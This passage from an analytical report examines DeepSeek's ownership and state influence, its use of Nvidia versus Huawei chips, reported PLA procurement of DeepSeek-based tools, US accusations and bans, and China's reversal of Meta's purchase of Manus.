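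Dina emphasised the founder instead, writing that the structure kept outside money "outside the wheel". Jiang and Chen similarly wrote that Liang's own investment would ensure he still steered the company. The second round gave this reading more support. Large state-owned companies paid billions of yuan for shares they cannot vote. 杨 reports that investors who asked for better terms through their fund managers mostly heard there was no room to negotiate. DeepSeek gave them little information about itself and turned away at least one investor that several funds had wanted to bring in. A company controlled by its state investors would be unlikely to treat them this way.

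The two readings rest on the same facts but differ over how much the fund's vote is worth. The vote gives the fund almost no power, because a shareholder with 0.4 percent can't win or block any decision if another has two-thirds. The stake is probably valuable mainly for the information it gives the fund. Chinese company law allows a direct shareholder to read the minutes of shareholders' meetings and to ask to inspect the accounts, whereas a limited partner in Chengyan is not a shareholder of DeepSeek. This access may be worth 2 billion yuan to a government that wants to know how its most famous lab is doing.

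The exception may also have a procedural explanation. According to 杨, one state investor stayed out of the second round because its own rules barred it from investing through a partnership. If the National AI Fund has a similar rule, its direct stake reflects how it manages public money rather than a demand for influence over DeepSeek. China Mobile evidently has no such rule, or got around it.

The founder's reading is stronger on ownership. It also fits Angela Zhang's argument that the state needs what the labs make, since a founder whose company investors were eager to fund was able to keep his votes. The timing gives some support to the rival idea that success brings state control. Known state investment in DeepSeek was zero when the company was obscure, 1 billion yuan in June 2026 and more than 28 billion four months later. But private investors, including Tencent and CATL, followed the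 same path for the same reason, which was to own part of a company whose value had risen tenfold since April. A telecom operator that sells computing power also has commercial reasons to be close to DeepSeek.

The shareholdings do not suggest a link to the military either. None of the 31 partners is one of the state arms groups that receive most of the PLA's AI spending, though the PLA could give DeepSeek a contract without owning shares in it.

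Liang keeps his votes but is not independent of the state. Officials screened his investors when the state owned no part of DeepSeek, and some of his staff reportedly need permission to go abroad, a restriction that no shareholder voted on. The new investors could add to this pressure informally. DeepSeek may come to depend on China Mobile's data centres or China Telecom's customers, and it would then have to listen to those companies whether or not they can vote. There is no evidence of this so far.

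### Documents that would settle the question

DeepSeek's articles of association would be the most useful document for establishing who controls the company. Chinese law lets a company like DeepSeek depart from the usual rule that votes follow capital, so the articles could give the National AI Fund a veto, or give Liang even more power than his shares do. IT之家's *DeepSeek关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026) reports that DeepSeek filed articles with the registry on 24 November 2026, along with a further change of investors, but does not describe the text of the articles or identify which investor changed.

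The partnership agreements would show whether Chengce can act without the limited partners' consent. Limited partners normally don't manage a partnership, but they may have the right to approve certain decisions or replace the general partner, which would make Liang's control of 24 percent of the votes less secure. A shareholders' agreement between Liang and the National AI Fund, if there is one, could give the fund a veto that the articles omit. Both kinds of agreement are usually private. A board seat would be easier to discover because the registry lists directors. No report on the two rounds mentions a director from the state fund.

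A stock-market listing would make much of this public, because a prospectus has to identify who controls the company and describe any unusual voting rights. DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities, now one of its larger investors, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, reports that DeepSeek plans to file a prospectus by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. The listing would also end the first investors' five-year lock-up early. If the partnerships then passed their shares to their members, China Mobile and the other state companies could get votes that they do not have now.

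## Which chips DeepSeek uses

DeepSeek probably still trains its models on chips from the American company Nvidia, although Chinese officials urged it in 2025 to use Huawei's instead. It runs some finished models on Huawei's chips and reportedly plans to train the next generation on them. Liang Wenfeng gave up almost no control over his company when it took state investment. Changing chips would slow its work and reduce performance, so whether DeepSeek switches is a harder test of officials' influence over it.

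### Why the choice matters

A lab needs chips to train a model and to run the finished model to answer users, which is called inference. Training keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Chinese chipmakers have had success with inference but struggle with training, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026).

AI models tolerate imprecise numbers, so chips can run them faster by calculating with fewer bits. A chip that can use 4-bit numbers does roughly twice as much work as one limited to 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, as ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* explains. Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, lacked built-in support even for the 8-bit format DeepSeek used, though its successor, the Ascend 950, handles 4-bit numbers. Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by connecting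 more of them. It said its CloudMatrix system, which joins 384 Ascend chips, had more raw calculating power than a leading Nvidia server, but the system uses much more electricity.

Most AI developers write their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a lab that switches from Nvidia to another company's chips has to rewrite and retest much of that code. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that Huawei's software is thought to be inferior.

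Reliability is mainly a problem in training, where the chips constantly exchange results and one fault can hold up the others or spoil the calculation. If a machine fails during inference, a few users wait longer. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes sudden jumps in the model's error during training. The company made its calculations exactly repeatable, partly so that engineers could trace hardware and software faults. Such faults are harder to trace on a chip whose software the engineers don't yet know well.

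Supply also limits which chips a lab can use. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, which ChinaTalk equates, after adjusting for quality, to one week of American production. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that only a fraction of the processors and memory stacks meet Huawei's target, so the company sells several weaker versions. DeepSeek also has to compete for Huawei's chips with other buyers, including military ones. Reuters found evidence of this military demand in procurement notices and patents.

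### The training failure of 2025

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips, and that the company had then tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on them. DeepSeek had persistent technical problems and never completed a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. R2 missed its expected May launch.

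Accounts of the episode differ on when officials made the request. The Decoder and TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles* (2025) place it after R1's release in January. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025), which credits the story to Reuters, ties it to the American ban in April on exporting the H20, a popular Nvidia chip, to China. A request soon after R1's release would fit the success theory, while one soon after the ban would fit the rivalry theory. Both accounts could be accurate, since the ban also came after R1's release, but in that case the date wouldn't show which theory is right.

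A later report by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr partly supports the Financial Times account. In ChinaTalk's translation, 36Kr's sources described a "relatively serious case of training failure" in mid-2025, when DeepSeek was adapting to different chips. Staff disagreed about the direction of training, and Liang made demands that were hard to reconcile in practice. The translated passages do not mention officials. Liang may have wanted the change of chips himself, since he could not count on getting Nvidia's.

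Huawei's chips also explain only part of the delay. TrendForce cites a June 2025 Reuters report that Liang was dissatisfied with R2's performance, as well as Chinese press reports that DeepSeek lacked good training data and high-end processors.

The cooperation continued after the failure. That August, DeepSeek released V3.1, an updated model trained with a number format that the company said it had designed for Chinese chips due out soon.

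### The chips behind V4

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, almost a year after R2 was expected. State media presented it as a break with Nvidia. Cheng (2026) wrote in China Daily's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* that DeepSeek had explicitly tuned the models for Chinese hardware. DeepSeek worked with the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon to make V4 run well on their chips. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*, DeepSeek departed from normal industry practice by not giving Nvidia or its American competitor AMD early access.

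All of this concerns running the model. DeepSeek did not disclose which processors it trained V4 on, as Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 is here* points out, and Huawei confirmed only that its Ascend 950 systems would support the finished model. According to the technical report, DeepSeek tested one technique, which lets chips calculate while they wait for data from one another, on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. The reported speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times are for general inference, and the code DeepSeek published at the time was for Nvidia's CUDA.

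Other passages in the report are strong circumstantial evidence that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips, and ChinaTalk reaches the same conclusion. In them, DeepSeek's engineers explain how they made the backward pass repeatable by giving separate memory buffers to each "SM", Nvidia's name for the processing units inside its chips. The backward pass is the step in which a model learns from its errors, and it happens only in training. The passages do not show which Nvidia chip DeepSeek used.

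American law bars exports of Blackwell chips to China. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells to develop its next model, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Intermediaries had reportedly installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, then dismantled the equipment after inspection and shipped it to China. Nvidia said that such a scheme "seems far-fetched" and that it had seen no evidence of one. Two months later an unnamed American official said that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not explain how the government knew, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026).

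ChinaTalk, by contrast, writes that DeepSeek was limited to Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell, and contrasts it with labs that relied on smuggled chips or rented Nvidia chips abroad. DeepSeek may have used both generations. The smuggling claim is plausible but unproven, because it comes from unnamed sources at a news outlet and in a government that wanted to restrict DeepSeek.

In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained the larger version of V4 on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines an existing model and usually takes far less computing than creating it, so the result does not show that Huawei's chips could have trained V4 from scratch.

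On 30 September DeepSeek released versions of several of its main software tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. In December it published the code it uses to run a newer model, V4.1 Flash, on Huawei's chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). It reportedly plans to train V5 mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026).

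### Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases

Chinese officials have pressured many companies besides DeepSeek. In August 2025, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and several smaller companies and asked them to justify buying the chip. The government also reviewed the security of Nvidia's processors and urged AI companies to buy Chinese ones during the review, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*.

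The next dispute was over the H200, a more powerful Hopper chip. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Chinese companies buy it, and the US government takes 25 percent of the sales. American conditions delayed shipments for months, and Beijing was also reluctant. By July 2026, Beijing was considering letting a few of the largest AI companies buy about 200,000 H200s, less than half of what they had requested. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was on the shortlist along with Alibaba and ByteDance.

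The first H200 chips arrived in August, for ByteDance and Tencent, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the American licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips but required most of them to stay outside mainland China. This gave the companies some of the computing power they wanted and left most of the mainland market to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers.

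### American restrictions and the price of a B300

In late 2026 Washington did more than Beijing to limit Chinese labs' use of Nvidia chips. It already barred exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the newer Rubin generation to China. Chinese companies could still rent these chips in other countries, because the rules covered where chips went, not who used them. The investor Stephen Wu gave the example of chips in Malaysia that were "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). A White House adviser said Moonshot had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. American guidance in June 2026 restated limits on chip purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but lawyers saw it as mostly a clarification (Liu, *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech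 firms?*, 2026).

Rental became much harder in November. Nvidia set a 51 percent quota of non-Chinese customers for partners that rent out its chips abroad (Downing, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, 2026). Chinese AI companies hurried to secure foreign capacity before Washington acted (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026).

On 16 November the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it said posed an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said everyone in China would have less advanced computing power and his company's next models would probably take longer to train. Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the H200, according to ABC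 News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). The same article cites an estimate, made before the rule, that foreign data centres could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. Ferreira (2026) reported in *China threatens "countermeasures" on the face of new AI GPU rental* that Beijing had threatened countermeasures.

The best chips had become scarce in China even before the new rule, as their prices show. According to 智东西's summary of The Information, the price of a server with eight Blackwell B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan ($2.8 million) during the four months of DeepSeek's second funding round, more than five times the price in most countries. At that price, the entire round would buy about 5,500 servers, or 44,000 chips. DeepSeek doubled the round partly because of these rising prices, which suggests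 that it still expected to buy Nvidia chips, or at least to pay prices that depended on them.

### Did officials direct DeepSeek?

On the available evidence, the request to use Ascend chips falls short of state direction. Most accounts say that officials "encouraged" or "urged" DeepSeek to use them. The company went back to Nvidia when the training failed, and nobody has reported a penalty. In China, encouragement from a regulator can be hard to refuse, and DeepSeek made a serious attempt to comply. But officials evidently accepted the result, or could not prevent it. The H200 licences are a clearer case of direction, because companies need official permission to import the chip.

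It is unclear how much the attempt set DeepSeek back. ChinaTalk writes that DeepSeek carried more of the burden of proving Chinese chips than any other lab. It thinks this used up money and staff, and probably caused a failed run that delayed V4 by months. Meanwhile, ByteDance's chatbot became the most downloaded in China, which ChinaTalk partly blames on Liang's lack of interest in commercial products. DeepSeek also benefited, according to Shan and Patel, who describe an exchange in which Huawei gains a frontier lab to prove its chips and DeepSeek gains computing power it cannot buy elsewhere.

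Less successful companies came under pressure too. Baidu, which was offering R1 to its own customers by early 2025, had to justify its H20 purchases. That fits the theory that rivalry with the United States leads to controls on a whole field. DeepSeek's treatment was still unusual, because the regulator asked the other companies about their purchases, while officials wanted DeepSeek to change the hardware behind its most important product. The accounts of the R2 episode mention no similar request to Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun. R1's fame may have made DeepSeek the most useful company for demonstrating what Huawei's chips could do.

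The H200 shortlist gives some support to Angela Zhang's bargaining argument. Beijing was willing to relax its own policy for the companies that most needed Nvidia chips, including DeepSeek. But the concession was small, and Nvidia soon stopped shipping the chip.

American restrictions will make it harder to tell whether official pressure explains DeepSeek's choice of chips. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who think tighter US rules will slow Chinese labs now and give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips. If DeepSeek trains V5 on Ascend chips in 2027, it may be following official wishes, but it may also have no other way to get enough computing power.

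## The Chinese military's use of DeepSeek models

The PLA began using DeepSeek's models within weeks of R1's release in January 2025. PLA units have since asked contractors for DeepSeek-based tools that translate documents, train hackers and control groups of drones. Procurement notices, patents and research papers document the military's interest fairly well. The evidence that DeepSeek itself takes part in this work is much weaker, and most of it comes from American officials who have not published their sources.

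### The first uses

The PLA first used DeepSeek for non-combat work. In March 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that military hospitals were using it to suggest treatment plans to doctors. According to *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, Nanjing's defence mobilisation office also issued a manual on using DeepSeek to plan evacuations. The party had earlier tried to censor reports that the PLA was using Baidu's model, Ernie, but state media publicised the military's interest in DeepSeek.

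In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. The vehicle ran on DeepSeek, according to Reuters, and party officials promoted it in press statements as an early example of what Chinese AI could do for the armed forces. DeepSeek's R1 model was less than six weeks old at the time, so Norinco can hardly have designed the vehicle around it. More likely, Norinco added a DeepSeek model to an existing vehicle and advertised the addition because DeepSeek had suddenly become famous.

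### What military units ask for

The PLA publishes many of its purchases on a procurement website. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, reviewed six months of notices for the Jamestown Foundation and found dozens that specified tools built on DeepSeek's models. The website posts around 25,000 notices a day, which would come to about 4.5 million in six months, so DeepSeek appears in a tiny fraction of them. Cheung and Lau acknowledge that the numbers are small but still consider the focus on DeepSeek significant.

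In its own search, Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It could not verify all of the tenders in the Jamestown collection. The dozen DeepSeek tenders suggest that military buyers thought of DeepSeek first, but they are too few to measure how much the PLA uses each model.

Later accounts sometimes inflate these figures. Charles Sun, a policy analyst, refers to hundreds of DeepSeek-specific tenders in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (QOSHE, 2026). According to Reuters, Cheung examined several hundred tenders in all, but he and Lau mention only dozens that named DeepSeek.

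The PLA wanted large AI models before DeepSeek became famous. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One buyer wanted "large foundation models" to work together on video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources. Another wanted software that would predict the course of events from reports about them. Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. A free model that a contractor can install quickly suits such projects well. This probably explains the PLA's rapid adoption of DeepSeek better than any arrangement with the company would.

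The study covers requests rather than purchases and excludes classified projects. Probasco and her colleagues don't cite individual documents because the documents are sensitive and no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check them.

Two of the three researchers published requests from after R1's release in April 2026. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, quote several that name DeepSeek:

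| Date | Buyer | Request |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A military unit in Anhui province | A practice network for cyber operations that works with "DeepSeek and other large models" and can attack and penetrate systems |
| May 2025 | A PLA research laboratory | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, for electromagnetic and infrared modelling with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B |
| August 2025 | A PLA unit | A system for translation, extracting key information, drafting documents, analysing flight paths and comparing images |
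| Not given | Not given | A command-and-control system for a group of unmanned vehicles |
| Not given | Not given | A model for use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems |

The May request is especially awkward for Washington because the laboratory asked by name for the H100, a chip that American rules had barred from export to China since 2022. It wanted the chips to run "DeepSeek-70B", which is probably a version of Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta, retrained by DeepSeek on R1's answers.

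McFaul and Bresnick also found requests for models made by Alibaba, iFlytek and others, so although DeepSeek leads the Reuters count, it is not the only company whose models the PLA seeks. They use the documents to argue for stricter chip controls, reasoning that the PLA deploys what the commercial labs build, so anything that slows the labs will also slow the PLA. This argument does not depend on whether a lab knows about its military users.

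### Claims in military research

Papers and patents describe more ambitious uses than most of the tenders, and they deserve more scepticism. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. The comparison is also odd, because the planners would have to finish a scenario every 17 seconds for two days without a break. The system's reported speed of about 200 scenarios a second suggests that ordinary simulation software did most of the computation.

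Beihang University, known for military aviation research, applied for a patent on using DeepSeek to improve the decisions of drone swarms that target small, slow, low-flying aircraft. The application describes an idea and is not evidence that the PLA has the product. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents it reviewed existed.

Cheung and Lau cite a paper from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology which claims that DeepSeek's design cuts training energy by about 40 percent compared with models like GPT-4. Another Chinese paper estimates that DeepSeek is about an eighth the size of GPT-4 and concludes that it can run on drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so the ratio is a guess. R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs a server full of data-centre chips, so only much smaller versions could fit on a drone.

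Other military researchers doubt that DeepSeek is ready for combat. Specialists at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy consider R1 too large for small autonomous platforms. According to Cheung and Lau, they recommend V3 as a more compact alternative but say that it reasons less deeply and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. (V3 is the same size as R1, which DeepSeek trained from it. V3 must have been confused with a smaller model, either by the specialists or in the summary of their work.) Defence institutes have complained of unstable response times and of tests with samples too small to prove anything. Some analysts also worry that enemies could study and manipulate an open model.

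*Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence by the security company Recorded Future, draws on PLA newspapers, research papers, patents, procurement records and contractors' publicity. It concludes that the PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025 and is likely using them for intelligence. The judgement about intelligence use is based on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for analysing publicly available information. Recorded Future warns that companies selling such tools have reason to exaggerate. It also warns that a model trained to conform with party ideology could make the PLA's intelligence analysis less objective.

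The same study found that Chinese military researchers very likely used foreign models too. In June 2024 a team from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities described an intelligence model they had built from Meta's Llama. The PLA's use of a company's model doesn't show that the company works for the PLA, whether the company is Meta or DeepSeek. Secret cooperation is more plausible for DeepSeek because the party can put pressure on it and not on Meta, but showing that it happened would require separate evidence.

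### From a request to a supplier

The August 2025 request shows how a military unit can get a DeepSeek-based system without dealing with DeepSeek. The unit described the functions it wanted and specified a DeepSeek model, and contractors could then bid for the work. McFaul and Bresnick do not name the winner, but Cheung and Lau describe a company that wins contracts of this kind, Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology.

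100 Trust is a private company with 266 employees in the Chinese city of Taiyuan. It sells servers with Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips, and may work on classified projects. The PLA and other defence customers have bought AI hardware worth tens of millions of yuan from it. Cheung and Lau count one of its DeepSeek contracts among the PLA's largest.

A contractor could fulfil a request like the one from August by installing DeepSeek's weights on servers at the unit's premises. It would not have to ask DeepSeek, as city governments did not have to with R1. The contractor might then train the model further on the unit's documents and add software that feeds the model intercepted messages or flight data. The finished system needs no internet connection.

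DeepSeek appears in such a purchase only as the name of a model in the technical requirements. If the system fails, the military unit complains to the contractor. DeepSeek could learn of the project from the public notice, but it has no practical way to stop the project once someone else has a copy of the weights.

This arrangement also helps explain why private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts, which fits CSET's earlier finding that most of the PLA's repeat AI suppliers reported no state ownership. Sun argues in the QOSHE article that when the same model is free to everyone, bidders compete on how fast they can turn it into a working system. Small technology firms are good at that. He also thinks they depend on Chinese chips, and that military contracts let them show their loyalty to the state that controls the supply.

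In February 2026 the procurement department of the PLA's Cyberspace Force banned 100 Trust from all military purchasing for a year because it had submitted false documents in a bid. The penalty also covered the company's legal representative and its bidding agent. The case doesn't show whether 100 Trust's DeepSeek systems worked, but it is a reason not to assume that every contract gave the military a useful system.

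### American accusations

The House Select Committee on China made the first detailed American accusations against DeepSeek in April 2025. According to its *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), DeepSeek passes Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party and adjusts its answers to match party propaganda. The committee also accuses the company of copying American models and acquiring Nvidia chips in breach of export controls.

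The report's main findings link DeepSeek to the military only indirectly. HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion* lists a finding that user data travels through infrastructure connected to a company the US government has designated a "Chinese military company". That company is China Mobile, which is on the Defense Department's 1260H list of such companies. China Mobile is also an ordinary telecom operator with about a billion customers, and using its network does not make a company a military supplier. China Mobile bought shares in DeepSeek in 2026, which brings the two closer, but the shares carry no voting rights.

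*The Select* (2025), the newsletter of the House Select Committee on China, mentions military research institutes that used DeepSeek's tools to write code and to develop models with possible uses in cyber warfare. In January 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports that Moolenaar based his account of Nvidia's help on documents from Nvidia. Such documents are good evidence about Nvidia's relations with DeepSeek, but they don't show that DeepSeek had relations with the Chinese military.

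A senior State Department official made a much stronger accusation in June 2025, telling Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided and will likely continue to provide support" to military and intelligence operations (interview carried by NDTV as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*). The official said that this went beyond open access to the models, that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and the wider defence industry.

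The official spoke anonymously and published no documents, and Reuters could not verify the procurement data. Even if the figure of 150 is right, it proves little, because every request for a DeepSeek-based tool mentions the company's name. The claim about technology services matters far more because, if true, it would make DeepSeek a supplier to the PLA rather than just the maker of a model that the PLA uses. But the official named no buyer, date or contract, and "technology services" could mean anything from custom engineering to a subscription that any customer can buy online.

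In October 2025 a State Department spokesperson repeated the accusation to Reuters in almost the same words. This made it the government's public position but added no evidence. American intelligence agencies may have evidence they can't reveal without exposing a source. Outsiders can't tell whether the accusation rests on sound secret intelligence or reads too much into public tenders.

An interagency committee with officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments approved adding DeepSeek to the US Entity List in 2025, but the Commerce Department had not published the listing by June 2026. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, another Reuters article, carried by the Miami Herald, reports that more than 100 companies had been approved but not yet listed. The department had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, because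 the administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

The delay is therefore not a sign that officials had changed their minds about DeepSeek. They may have approved the listing without proof of military work, since the alleged use of shell companies to obtain American chips might have been enough by itself. The committee's reasons remain secret. To explain the case against DeepSeek, Reuters could cite only accusations by the State Department official and complaints from Anthropic and OpenAI that DeepSeek had tried to extract their models' capabilities.

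In September 2026 three American security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on a vast scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". If that is true, officials knew what the labs were doing, but it doesn't follow that officials, let alone the armed forces, told them to do it.

### The ban in civilian agencies

On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order is the most concrete American measure so far, but it is unrelated to the PLA. Agencies could apply for exceptions if removal would disrupt essential work. DHS disclosed the order only in October, according to *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026).

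Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the risks the department cited for its order. The department says DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities can access private companies' infrastructure. It also says the service collects personal information, and that an American official's prompts could reveal useful information about government programmes. It adds that the iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities and the models "may contain malware". None of the quoted risks involves work for the Chinese military, and the department describes DeepSeek as a "privately-owned company".

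The evidence for these risks is partly public. The order cites DeepSeek's own privacy policy, a security company's analysis of the app and a House committee report. The policy and the app analysis are easier to check than anything in the State Department official's interview, and they give a government good reason to keep its staff off DeepSeek's website. They apply less well to other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, which the order also covers. A government agency or PLA unit that runs the weights on its own servers sends no prompts to DeepSeek in Hangzhou. The main reason to restrict these products is that the models themselves may contain flaws or malware.

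The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that the order does not apply to private companies or individuals. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025, also over data concerns.

China's government responded to the American ban the day after it became public. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused Washington of "overstretching" national security and said that China would protect its companies' rights. The commerce ministry called the ban discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" against any substantive harm, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. In the reported replies, neither ministry addressed the earlier claim that DeepSeek helps the PLA.

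DeepSeek has said almost nothing. The headline of Chan (2026), *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, is wrong, because the article attributes the angry response to the foreign ministry and says that the company did not immediately reply. DeepSeek, Norinco and the Chinese defence ministry also did not answer Reuters' questions about military uses of AI in October 2025. A company with nothing to hide might still stay silent, because a public denial could sound in China like a refusal to help the PLA. Admitting to military work would invite American sanctions.

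### Evidence that would show military direction

Evidence of military direction would differ from what researchers have found so far. The clearest evidence would be a PLA contract for custom work by DeepSeek. An award notice naming DeepSeek or High-Flyer as the supplier would also suggest direction, as would a subcontract from a company like 100 Trust. A joint laboratory with a military institute, or a patent shared between the institute and DeepSeek's engineers, would suggest close cooperation but would not show who chose the work.

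Some of the evidence might concern the models rather than contracts. DeepSeek could give the PLA a version that nobody else can download, train one on military data, or give military users a model months before its public release. Any of these would require the company's active help. An order moving DeepSeek's researchers from one project to another for military reasons would be even stronger evidence, but it might be given only by telephone and leave no written record.

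Reuters, Cheung and Lau, and McFaul and Bresnick found that the PLA asks for DeepSeek's models by name, that contractors sell systems built on them, and that military researchers write about them. None of them reports that the armed forces directed DeepSeek. The State Department's claim about technology services is the only known allegation that the company worked directly for the PLA, and no public evidence supports it. The department's word "willingly" fits a company that chose to help at least as well as one that the armed forces directed.

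R1's success brought DeepSeek many military users, but the company has no known military customer. Public records can't rule out a classified contract, though the PLA has little need for one because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. If DeepSeek stopped publishing them, units that wanted the newest model would have to get it from the company, with the company's knowledge.

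## The reversed sale of Manus and the limits on American capital

China's harshest known intervention in an AI company since DeepSeek released R1 concerned Manus, a start-up that built its product on other companies' models and does not train frontier models itself. In April 2026 the government ordered Meta to undo its roughly $2 billion purchase of Manus, four months after Manus announced the sale. A few days before the order, Bloomberg reported that officials were telling Chinese labs to refuse American money. The Manus case suggests that a company need not succeed at the frontier before the state intervenes.

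### What Meta bought

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research on its own by browsing websites, writing code and drafting reports. Xiao Hong's company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it released Manus in March 2025. Access required an invitation code, and some people resold theirs. State media and analysts hailed Manus as a possible next DeepSeek, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Become Manus’ Largest Shareholder Amid Beijing’s Order* (2026).

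The comparison with DeepSeek was generous to Manus, because DeepSeek trains its own models, while Manus wrote a framework that works on top of existing Western ones, as China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026) explains. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* describes an argument over whether Manus had made a technical breakthrough or cleverly combined other companies' tools. Manus never disclosed enough to settle it.

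In April 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round that valued Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, at about $500 million. That summer the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It also stopped serving users in China. By the end of the year its annual recurring revenue, roughly a year's income from its current subscriptions, had reached $100 million. On 29 December Manus announced it was joining Meta. Neither company published the price, and press estimates ranged from $2 billion to more than $3 billion.

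### The order of 27 April

In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would assess with other agencies whether the sale complied with rules on export control, technology transfer and outbound investment. On 27 April a different body prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to revoke it. This was the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top planning agency. The decision and Xinhua's report of it, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), were each one sentence long. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the decision the first publicly confirmed use of the security review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

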